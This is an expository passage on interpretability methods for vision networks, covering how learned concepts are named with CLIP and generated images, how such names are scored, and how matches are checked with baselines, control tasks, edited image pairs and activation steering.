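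Reverse probing therefore shows that the network groups red squares together, even though it has no direction for red. Later layers may still be unable to use colour easily, because they could not read it from layout 2 with one weighted sum. Laina and colleagues see their method as a complement to linear probes.

Laina and colleagues used their method on ImageNet to compare networks trained without labels. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so they added labels for other objects, scenes, materials and textures, predicted by classifiers trained on other collections. Two clusters from one network contained French horns, and ImageNet's labels could not distinguish the clusters. Adding the label "person" let the method's classifier separate photographs of someone playing the instrument from those of the instrument alone.

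The table gives the mutual information on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and shows how it changed when they added one group of labels to ImageNet's own:

| Network | ImageNet labels only | With objects | With scenes | With materials | With textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

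Scenes and materials helped explain MoCo-v1's clusters slightly more than additional objects did. MoCo-v3, a later version, formed clusters much closer to ImageNet's classes, although it was also trained without labels. For this model, the extra groups of labels added little. Adding labels cannot reduce the true mutual information, so the negative value for textures must come from the classifier's errors. Differences of a few tenths are therefore hard to interpret.

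The scores mostly agreed with those of ordinary linear probes. Among ResNet50 networks, the original DINO had a probe accuracy of 75.3% on ImageNet classes and a mutual information of 68.7 with all the labels. OBoW, another network trained without labels, had a lower accuracy of 73.8% but a higher mutual information of 71.5. Methods that form clusters during training generally did better on this score than their probe accuracy would suggest. This may be partly because the score is higher for representations that k-means divides cleanly.

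The clustering also discards information. If a property changes the activations only slightly, k-means may put images with and without it in the same cluster. The reverse classifier then cannot detect the property, even if a linear probe predicts it perfectly from the activations. More clusters preserve finer differences but raise the unnormalised mutual information, so scores are comparable only between networks tested with the same number of clusters.

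## Naming learned concepts without a labelled list

Labelled collections supply only the names that someone thought to annotate. To go beyond them, researchers use models trained on images and text to suggest names. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large set of unlabelled images and collect those that most activate a learned concept.
2. Give these images to a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text, and ask it for possible names.
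3. Score each name on new images, for instance by checking whether pictures of the named thing activate the concept.
4. Keep the name with the highest score, or none if every score is low.

Researchers developed many of these methods for the individual units of a layer but, like Network Dissection, they also work for learned concepts.

### MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

Two methods from 2022, MILAN and *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced parts of this procedure. For MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues asked people to describe sets of images that strongly activated a unit, then trained a model to write such descriptions for other units. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

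CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions because it relies on CLIP. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together so that a photograph and its caption produce similar vectors. The inner product of the two vectors estimates how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect computes this for every image and each of 20,000 common English words. It also records a unit's average activation in each image, then selects the word that best fits the images in which the unit is active.

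Simply choosing the best-fitting word would favour words that fit almost any image. The score for a word t therefore has a correction:

score = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

The score of a word t for a unit is log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where B is the set of images that most activate the unit, p(t | B) is the product of the word's probabilities for those images, p(t) is its probability in general, and λ sets how strongly the score penalises words that are probable in general. Suppose B has three images. "Animal" has a probability of 0.6 for each and 0.4 in general, while "dog" has 0.5 for each and 0.1 in general. With λ = 1, "animal" scores log(0.216/0.4) = −0.62 and "dog" scores log(0.125/0.1) = 0.22, so "dog" is the better label. Oikarinen and Weng recommend a version that gives each image a probability of belonging to B instead of a fixed cutoff.

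Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name is the class name. A sentence model converted the chosen and correct names into vectors, and the score was their cosine similarity. The method scored 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names. MILAN scored 0.28. Using Broden's images instead of ImageNet's lowered the score for the 20,000-word list from 0.53 to 0.39. In hidden layers, where the correct names are unknown, Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

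### Proposing names and testing them on generated images

Two methods from April 2026 address different weaknesses of this approach. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, replaced the fixed word list with a loop:

1. LINE measures a unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It puts the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones on a scoreboard, and rescores them on generated images.
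2. A language model receives the names and scores and proposes a new name. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, it might propose "red fruit".
3. An image generator produces five pictures of the proposed thing, with varied angles and lighting.
4. The unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the name's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader name to cover the best three, and LINE tests that too. LINE then keeps the highest-scoring name. For one unit, early names including "pool table" and "dumbbell" led to "weightlifting". The broader name proposed at the end, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

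Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated 100 units in each of six networks with CoSy, a test that generates images from a unit's name and mixes them with unrelated control images. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image, so chance level is 0.5. LINE averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. For about a quarter of units, the winning name was not in the starting vocabulary.

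LINE and CoSy used the same image generator, which could favour LINE. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'. Zaigrajew and colleagues also ran a test without generated images. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimated how well each name fitted each photograph, and they correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. LINE's average correlation was about twice CLIP-Dissect's, but only 15% higher than that of Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of the most activating images and summarises the captions with a language model. That 15% lead depends on two vision transformers for which a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect, and on the four convolutional networks Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead on average.

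The loop can also fail to find a good name if its initial concepts are too far from the right one. One unit responded to graduation clothes, but none of the initial ImageNet classes led the search towards them, and LINE never found the name. For a polysemantic unit, the loop may explore only one of the unit's meanings.

### Adding similar images that do not activate the concept

If cats often appear in cardboard boxes, the images that most activate a "carton" concept may all contain cats. A naming model cannot determine from these images alone whether the concept represents the carton or the cat. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds contrastive images. For each strongly activating image, the method finds the image with the most similar CLIP vector among those that activate the concept less than average. For a cat in a box, this might be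 a cat on a sofa.

They use the pairs twice. First, a vision-language model receives both sets and proposes names for what only the activating images contain. In a test on 200 learned concepts with three names each, this produced 529 different names, compared with 390 from activating images alone. Second, they remove what the paired images share. If p is the CLIP vector of an activating image and n that of its contrastive partner, both of length one, the adjusted vector is

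v = p − γ(p·n)n,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Their method adds up the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the concept more strongly, and selects the name whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the sum.

Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions in CLIP's space, the activating image is p = (0.6, 0.8) and the contrastive image is n = (0, 1). Without the adjustment, "cat" scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. The adjusted vector v is (0.6, 0) with γ = 1 and (0.6, 0.4) with γ = 0.5, so "carton" scores higher in both cases. Something similar happened with a learned concept that other methods named "spider" or "garden spider". The adjusted vectors gave "spider web", and one of the five most activating images did show a web without a spider.

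Bouanani and colleagues compared methods on 200 units or learned concepts from each of two convolutional networks and two SAEs. The table gives the average activation on images generated from the chosen name, as a percentage of the highest activation on any photograph. All methods could choose from ImageNet's larger list of class names and the names proposed with contrastive images.

| Method | TopK SAE | ReLU SAE | ResNet50 | ResNet101 |
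|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 41.2 | 41.7 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| Linear Explanations | 56.8 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 |
| SemanticLens (no contrastive adjustment) | 53.6 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 39.8 |

The standard errors are about two points, so some of the leads over CLIP-Dissect are small relative to that error. Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with SigLIP's estimates across many photographs, at 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the contrastive method. Linear Explanations chooses names to fit all of a unit's activations, including weak ones.

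Subtracting too much can remove the concept itself. For a learned concept that responded to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. With γ = 1, the subtraction suppressed what elephants share with other animals, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where activating and contrastive images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The correlation was 0.25 with γ = 0.5 and 0.22 with γ = 1, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.23. But the contrastive images helped with one concept that several methods had named after the close-up imaging technique. The inactive images used the same technique, and the contrastive method chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

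### Naming a direction without images

For an SAE fitted to CLIP's activations, a learned concept's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. A researcher can therefore name the concept by choosing the text with the highest cosine similarity to that direction, without collecting any images. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, January 2026) used this method for the Concept Foundation Model. The researchers fitted a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 concepts to individual patch embeddings, so that each concept has a location in the image. Before fitting, they averaged the embeddings of patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, represents as similar, which makes the concept maps less noisy.

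Comparing a concept's direction directly with text worked for broad concepts but failed for specific ones. The later concepts in a Matryoshka SAE mainly add detail, so the direction for baked potatoes contained mostly the difference between baked potatoes and potatoes in general. The closest text to that direction was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

The repair is to add the broad concept back before choosing a name. Wittenmayer and colleagues call concept i a parent of concept j if i is active in at least 75% of the patches where j is active, counting patches in proportion to j's strength. They then compare the texts with

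b + dⱼ + the sum of dᵢ over all parents i,

where dⱼ is the direction of concept j and b is a constant vector that the SAE's decoder adds to every reconstruction. The full version also weights each direction by how strongly its concept is active in the child's top patches. With "potatoes" added back, the closest text was "baked potato". Requiring the two concepts to be active in the same patch matters, since "field" might otherwise become a parent of "cow" merely because cows often stand in fields.

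The vocabulary combines common words, phrases from image captions, and words and expressions that people rated as reasonably concrete. Each entry appears in sentence templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives, such as "a photo of someone …" for verbs, because noun templates alone would favour nouns.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the names by asking a language model with image input whether each of the ten concepts reported for a COCO photograph was present in it. The share judged present was 42.8 percentage points higher than for random names from the same dictionary. Two earlier SAE-based methods improved on their own random names by 26.2 and 20.4 points. The test only checks whether the named thing is somewhere in the photograph, so a name can pass even if the concept is active in the wrong place.

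### How a wrong name can score well

A score based on generated images can miss errors in both directions. Suppose a learned concept has a strength of 10 on striped clothing, 1 on plain clothing and 0 on everything else. The control images contain no clothes, and one in ten pictures generated for "clothing" shows striped clothing.

| Name | AUC | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1 | 1.9 |
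| Striped clothing | 1 | 10 |
| Red striped scarf | 1 | 10 |

AUC cannot distinguish the three names, because any picture of clothes activates the concept more than the control images do. Average strength, which LINE uses, shows that "clothing" is too broad but not that "red striped scarf" is too narrow. Similar images that do not activate the concept would help show that "clothing" is too broad, since they would include plain clothes. Detecting that "red striped scarf" is too narrow requires images of other striped clothes.

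The models involved also add errors. If the image generator cannot draw a concept, the concept's correct name gets a low score, as Zaigrajew and colleagues found for abstract names such as "weighted axis". For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues switched to a more capable model because the vision-language models they had used on ordinary photographs tended to suggest general, non-medical names. When one model proposes names and a similar one scores them, the two models may make the same mistakes.

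### Evaluating names on more than the strongest activations

A name that fits the most strongly activating images may not fit moderately activating ones. A learned concept whose top images are all spider webs might also respond, less strongly, to lace and fishing nets. Human ratings usually cover only the top images, so they would miss this. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured the correlation between a unit's activations and people's judgments of whether the named concept was present, across all of ImageNet's validation images.

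Paying three people to label every image for a single name would cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper, but might not include the concept at all. They therefore drew images with probabilities proportional to

| standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate |,

plus a small constant so that any image could appear. "Standardised" means measured in standard deviations from the average. Images that are informative about the correlation appear more often, and the calculation corrects for this. If an image is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample, it counts one-tenth as much. This sampling reached the same accuracy with about one-thirtieth of the labels.

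The workers also made mistakes in about 13% of their judgements. If a concept is present in 1% of images and two workers both report it in an image, the probability that they are right is only

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31.

If SigLIP's estimate for that image is 0.5 rather than 0.01, the probability rises to 0.98. Combining the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimates cut the number of judgements needed by another factor of about five. With 90 images and two workers per image, testing a name cost $0.72.

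Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods on 100 units from each of two networks. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per unit, had the highest average correlation at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments with generated and edited images, both rely on large language models and scored only 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the names from these two methods are too specific because the methods focus on the strongest activations, and that the names vary more in quality between units.

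Linear Explanations may have an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose names. When the calculation assumed the same 1% probability for every image, it still came first, but its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet50 was small (0.178 against 0.158, with standard errors of about 0.01). The study covered only units in late layers. Its authors expect methods based on top images to do better on SAEs, whose learned concepts tend to have a single meaning.

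A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance in activations. Workers' errors lower this figure, but one name is also often not enough. In an automated test on the vision transformer, allowing Linear Explanations to combine several weighted concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, raised its correlation from 0.30 to 0.35.

### Concepts that resist a short name

This procedure would probably misname several kinds of concept in the dictionary that Fel and colleagues fitted for DINOv2. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts was an "Elsewhere" concept. It activates on the grass or furniture around the animal, but it disappeared when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the image. A map of its activity would suggest the name "background", but a more accurate description would be "a part of the image that is not the rabbit, when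 there is a rabbit". Contrastive images could reveal the difference, because a similar meadow without a rabbit should not activate the concept.

The 50 concepts most important for dividing an image into regions all followed the outlines of objects. They were active along animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins, so a model that names objects could give each a different name and miss what they have in common. Fel and colleagues altered images, for example by blurring away shadows, and found that the concepts important for estimating depth fell into three main groups. One group responded to converging perspective lines, another to soft shadows, and the third to abrupt changes in texture. Some concepts responded to a mix of these cues.

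Hundreds of concepts were active only in DINOv2's registers and responded to properties of the whole photograph, such as motion blur, lighting or the distortion of a wide-angle lens. Some naming methods crop the active region, but that is impossible here because registers have no location in the image. Other concepts come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Each has a short name, but naming them separately hides that they are two ends of one scale.

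A name may also fail because the concept is not a direction. Fel and colleagues hypothesize that concepts are bounded regions, partly because of how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so its output always lies between those vectors. The layer then adds several heads' outputs together. If this geometry carries over to whole concepts, moving further along the "rabbit" direction would eventually leave the region that represents rabbits. A name chosen from the most activating patches would give little information about where that region ends. Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as compatible with this hypothesis, not as proof of it.

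### What a missing name means

When no name scores well, the fit may have failed, the vocabulary may lack the right word, or the network may use a property that people have no word for. Each explanation needs a different check.

Retraining with another random seed helps detect a failed fit, because a concept that does not return may be an accident of training. Top images with nothing in common are another sign of a failed fit. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' study, people rated more than half of the concepts they saw as mostly or completely consistent, so incoherent images would not explain most missing names in that dictionary, although the raters saw only the five most activating images for each concept. Coherent images do not rule out a poor fit, since an "animal" concept that has lost giraffes through absorption would still look coherent.

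A researcher can test the vocabulary by adding words and checking whether the score improves. The original list for the skin-lesion network contained only eight diagnoses. After Bouanani and colleagues added names proposed with contrastive images, their method with γ = 1 assigned one of the new names to 59 of 64 learned concepts, and the average correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.22. Most of these concepts had lacked a good name because the original list did not contain one.

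A longer list does not help when the property needs a sentence to describe it, as the "Elsewhere" concepts do. Such a property can still be important to the network and easy for people to understand once described. Some learned concepts do not describe the photograph. One concept in DINOv2's dictionary is active on the class token of every image and nowhere else. Fel and colleagues suggest that it identifies the token to the rest of the network, in which case any name taken from its top images would be wrong.

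## Checking that a match is real and that the network uses the concept

Suppose a learned concept matches the label "boat" with an F1 score of 0.6. The match could be luck, since the search chose the best of thousands of candidates, so researchers compare it with baselines that contain no real concept. Or the concept could respond to the water around boats, so they also need images in which only the boat changes. Even if the concept does respond to boats, the rest of the network might ignore it. Researchers have to change the activations themselves to find out whether the network uses the concept.

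### Matches by luck

The best match in a large dictionary can look good even if no learned concept has anything to do with the label. Take ten images, four of them striped, and suppose that each concept is active on four images picked at random. There are 210 ways to pick four images out of ten, so each concept has a 1 in 210 chance of matching "striped" perfectly. In a dictionary of 128 such concepts, the chance that at least one does so is

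1 − (209/210)¹²⁸ = 0.46.

With 4,096 concepts and only a few images, a perfect match by chance is practically certain. With thousands of images, perfect chance matches disappear, but the best of 4,096 partial matches still tends to score higher than the best of 128.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* confirms this with an untrained SAE, whose weights are random. Its matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 concepts, on both CUB and COCO and for both CLIP and DINOv2. An untrained SAE is one of several possible baselines:

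| Baseline | What a good match would mean |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The search or probe can fit labels that mean nothing |
| Randomly active concepts | The number of concepts and how often they are active are enough to produce the match |
| Untrained dictionary, trained network | Random directions match the label, so fitting the dictionary added nothing |
| Untrained network | The match comes from the pixels and the network's design, and training added nothing |

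A researcher who checks a match against shuffled labels has to repeat the whole search for every shuffle, including the choice of the best concept. Testing only the concept that matched best in the original search would not account for the luck involved in selecting it.

An untrained dictionary is a stricter baseline than randomly active concepts, because its random directions still give weighted sums of real activations. Photographs of similar scenes have similar activations and tend to activate the same concepts in the untrained dictionary, so a label such as "beach" could match one of those concepts moderately well.

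An untrained network tests a different claim, since even random layers pass on some information about colour and brightness. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, mention this baseline for measuring false alarms. They note that concept classifiers are often less accurate on an untrained network, so a low rate of false alarms there may not carry over to a trained one.

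### Control tasks for probes

Probes can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language network. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might have label 12 in every sentence. A probe can predict such labels in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

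| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform the real task equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units memorises arbitrary labels nearly as well as it performs the real task, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

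Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

A researcher could assign "yes" or "no" at random to each ImageNet class, train a probe to predict these labels, and test it on new photographs of the same classes. If this probe scored 85% and a probe for "striped" scored 90%, the "striped" probe might mostly have learned which classes tend to be striped, such as zebras and tigers.

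*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports the use of baselines but criticises control tasks as a way of making them. A control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control task a poor imitation of the real one. The image version has the same weakness, because all shirts would share one control label even though some are striped and others plain.

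Shuffling labels within groups avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's activations will lead to a successful answer when inserted elsewhere. Success depends partly on where in the text the activations come from, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, labels were shuffled only among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes had a higher AUC than the control probes, by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so they had detected more than position. A vision researcher could similarly shuffle "sky" labels among patches at the same height in the image. A probe that had learned only that sky is usually at the top would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

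### Testing the metrics themselves

Baselines can also show whether a metric is informative. If an SAE scores as well before training as after it, a high score is not evidence that training found anything. In June 2026, the team that developed FBMP compared trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and randomly active concepts on CLIP's activations. They tested their matching score, their TAPAScore (which measures whether a concept's activity changes when someone edits the matching attribute in an image) and three metrics from earlier work:

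| Metric | What it measures | Result for the two baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Overlap between learned concepts and labels | Clearly lower than for trained SAEs |
| TAPAScore | Response to edited attributes | Close to zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a concept | Little different from trained SAEs |
| FMS | How well a predictor can relate the codes to attributes | Little different on CUB, but lower on COCO |
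| CKNNA | Whether images with similar activations also have similar codes | Lower for random activity, but higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

CKNNA's result may arise because random weighted sums tend to preserve distances between activation vectors, so an untrained SAE can keep similar images together without isolating any concept. The test is somewhat unfair to MS, because MS was designed for individual concepts and the team averaged it over a whole dictionary. The test also doesn't show that FMS is generally uninformative, because FMS failed on only one of the two collections.

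An SAE with entirely random weights is an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the test harder by keeping only part of each SAE random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 concepts on a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model, under three restrictions:

- The dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values, while the encoder learned as usual.
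- The encoder's weights stayed random, while the dictionary and the thresholds for activity learned as usual.
- The dictionary's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

Korznikov and colleagues used the single best learned concept to classify texts by properties such as sentiment, topic or language. In one comparison of BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy was 70% for a normally trained SAE, 70% with a random dictionary and 65% with a random encoder, while guessing would give 50%. They explain that for any category, some of the tens of thousands of concepts will fit it by chance.

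On most of their measures, the SAE with the 0.8 limit came closest to normal training. A language model's descriptions of its learned concepts predicted which texts would activate them with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. But this SAE could still have learned a great deal within the limit. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity near zero. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting value. The random dictionary also had a trained encoder, which could learn when each concept should be active. The random encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its concepts had descriptions with an accuracy above 70%.

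Korznikov and colleagues also showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence of real concepts. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in real networks, all four SAE variants explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

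### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A match can beat all these baselines and still have the wrong name, as when a concept for water matches "boat". One way to check is to remove the boat from a photograph but leave the water. If the concept remains active, it was responding to something other than the boat.

The FBMP team made two collections of such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model:

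| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | Birds from CUB | Everyday scenes from COCO |
| Edit | Replaces one attribute with another, such as a plain breast with a spotted one | Removes every instance of one kind of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Labels covered | 43 attributes | 79 objects |

For synCUB, the team gave Flux2 the original photograph and a second one showing the desired attribute, and instructed it to preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. They did not add objects to COCO scenes because the results would often be implausible, such as a car in place of a table.

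TAPAScore, short for Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, uses the matches between labels and learned concepts found on the original photographs. If several concepts match a label, they count as active when at least one of them is. For each pair, the change δ is 1 if the matched concepts become active after the edit, −1 if they become inactive and 0 if nothing changes. Δadd is the average change for the attribute that the edit adds, and Δrem is the average for the one it removes. The score is

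TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. The added attribute's concepts are active in 10 images before the edit and 65 after it, so Δadd = 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55. The removed attribute's concepts are active in 80 images before and 50 after, so Δrem = 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. The score is 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. A concept that responds only to water would add nothing to the score when the edit removes the boat, even if it matched "boat" well in the original images.

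The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where Δadd is always zero because there are no additions. Scores from the two collections are therefore not directly comparable.

### When better matches respond less to edits

For SAEs trained on CLIP's activations, the matching score and TAPAScore often diverged as dictionaries grew:

| SAE variant | TAPAScore on synCUB | TAPAScore on synCOCO |
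|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Closely follows the matching score | Rises at first, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Closely follows the matching score | Rises up to 2,048 concepts, then levels off |
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply while matching continues to improve | Rises at first, then falls |
| JumpReLU | Roughly stable while matching improves at larger sizes | Falls only at 4,096 concepts |

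On synCOCO, the turning point for BatchTopK and TopK was between about 512 and 1,024 concepts. Across all variants and dictionary sizes, matching scores correlated positively with TAPAScore on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero with FBMP and negative when each label had only one matched concept.

A likely reason for the divergence is that a larger dictionary contains more concepts that merely co-occur with a label. On ordinary photographs, a concept for harbours can match "boat" as well as a concept for boats does, and the search selects whichever scores higher.

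The team recommends dictionaries of moderate size, but the evidence depends on the network. With DINOv2, TAPAScore fell much less at large sizes, and Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on synCUB with the largest dictionaries. The SAEs were also trained only on CUB or COCO images, so the best size could differ for a dictionary trained on the much larger ImageNet.

A high TAPAScore would mean little if edits changed everything else too, so the team measured how often the concepts matched to unedited attributes switched on or off. They did so in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The higher figure need not be an error, because bird attributes overlap. If "yellow throat" and "yellow crown" share a learned concept for yellow, changing the throat can affect both. These percentages also include random switching in both directions, which would cancel out in TAPAScore.

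### What edited images leave uncertain

Some edits failed, so the team trained a classifier to detect suspicious pairs and manually reviewed the ones it flagged. For synCOCO, they also manually reviewed all 2,504 pairs that had passed the classifier and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

For synCUB, they did not review all the pairs that passed. In a later blind check of 150 of them, they rejected 10.7%, which they take as an estimate of the remaining error rate. The true rate may be higher. In the same check they rejected 20.7% of 150 flagged pairs, but the original review had removed only 130 pairs, about 8% of those flagged, so the two reviews seem to have applied different standards.

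Edited images may also differ from real photographs in ways that people overlook. The team's classifier for COCO objects had an F1 score of 0.63 on original images and 0.42 on edited ones, and they attribute the drop to this difference. A concept's activation might change because of traces of the editing. Removing a boat also removes its reflection and wake, so a concept that responds to either would be mistaken for a boat detector.

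TAPAScore also depends on the original labels. If most images labelled "striped breast" were mislabelled, the search would select the wrong concepts before any editing took place.

### Changing activations to test use

To test whether the output depends on a learned concept, researchers change the activations along its direction and run the remaining layers.

TCAV approximates this by calculating how the class score would respond to a tiny step. Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), from Pfau and colleagues, takes an actual step. If v is the concept's direction, with length one, and pₖ(a) is the probability that the rest of the network gives to class k for activations a, the effect on photograph x is

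s(x) = pₖ(f(x) + αv) − pₖ(f(x)).

Here f(x) is the layer's activations and α is the step size, which was 10 in their experiments. A class's score S is the fraction of its photographs for which s(x) is zero or positive, minus 0.5. If adding stripes raises the zebra probability in 80 of 100 zebra photographs and lowers it in the other 20, S is 0.30. S ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, although Doumanoglou and colleagues report it on a scale from −1 to 1.

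S measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. A change of 0.0001 in the same direction for every photograph gives the most extreme score possible. Pfau and colleagues also found that scores increase in layers closer to the output. They attribute this to the remaining layers becoming almost linear, which gives a step in any fixed direction nearly the same effect on every image. Doumanoglou and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, which may partly explain why all methods scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on two of the networks they tested.

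Even a meaningless direction usually has some effect, so RCAV needs a baseline too. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the images that define the concept, fit a new direction, and calculate its score. They repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of these directions whose scores are at least as far from zero as the original direction's score. If 10 of the 500 meet this condition, p is 0.02.

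They compared this with two other tests, using texture concepts for the class "great white shark" because textures such as stripes seemed irrelevant to it. The table shows how often each test nevertheless declared an effect, before correcting for the number of tests:

| Test | With RCAV's score | With TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
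| t-test, as in TCAV | 93% | 100% |

With shuffled labels and a correction for multiple tests, RCAV produced no false alarms. Uniformly random directions may be too easy a baseline because most of them point where real activations hardly vary. Directions fitted to real activations are more similar to a real concept's direction than random ones are, even when the labels are meaningless. The percentages depend on the assumption that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody has verified.

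### Why a readable concept may have no effect

A layer can carry information about a concept that later layers do not use, as with the microscope artifact in the skin-cancer classifier. Changing the concept's strength then does not change the output. Ivanova and colleagues cite a language experiment in which probes could decode a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs, even though the random insertion made it useless for the task.

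The network may still use the concept even if the test finds no effect. It might use the concept for a class that the researcher did not test. Another part of the activations might carry the same information, so changing one copy makes little difference. The predicted probability may also be so close to 0 or 1 that it barely changes. In a two-class classifier, adding 1 to the score that is converted into a probability raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.999 to 0.9996.

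If adding stripes to the activations of a horse photograph raises the zebra probability, the later layers can respond to stripes. But this doesn't show how stripes affect the network's output on ordinary photographs. For example, if all the zebra photographs in a collection have equally strong stripes, stripes cannot explain why the network is more confident about some than others.

### Edits outside the normal range

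More generally, an edit can produce activations that no image would. If a layer outputs only zero or positive values, subtracting a direction may make some of them negative, and the next layer never received negative values from it in training. Even if none become negative, a large edit could produce values that never occur together. The output would then show how the network responds to such activations, which may have little to do with how it processes photographs.

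One reply is that the size of the step often makes little difference. Pfau and colleagues trained a network to detect cancer in images of tissue, after artificially increasing the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. Working only from activations, RCAV had to predict which of two images would be more sensitive to the change:

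| Step size, α | Average effect on the probability | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

The average effect grows in proportion to the step size up to a step of 10, then grows by a factor of 15 when the step increases from 10 to 100. This suggests that the network behaves differently at the largest step, although the ordering remains accurate. The results cover one layer and one concept.

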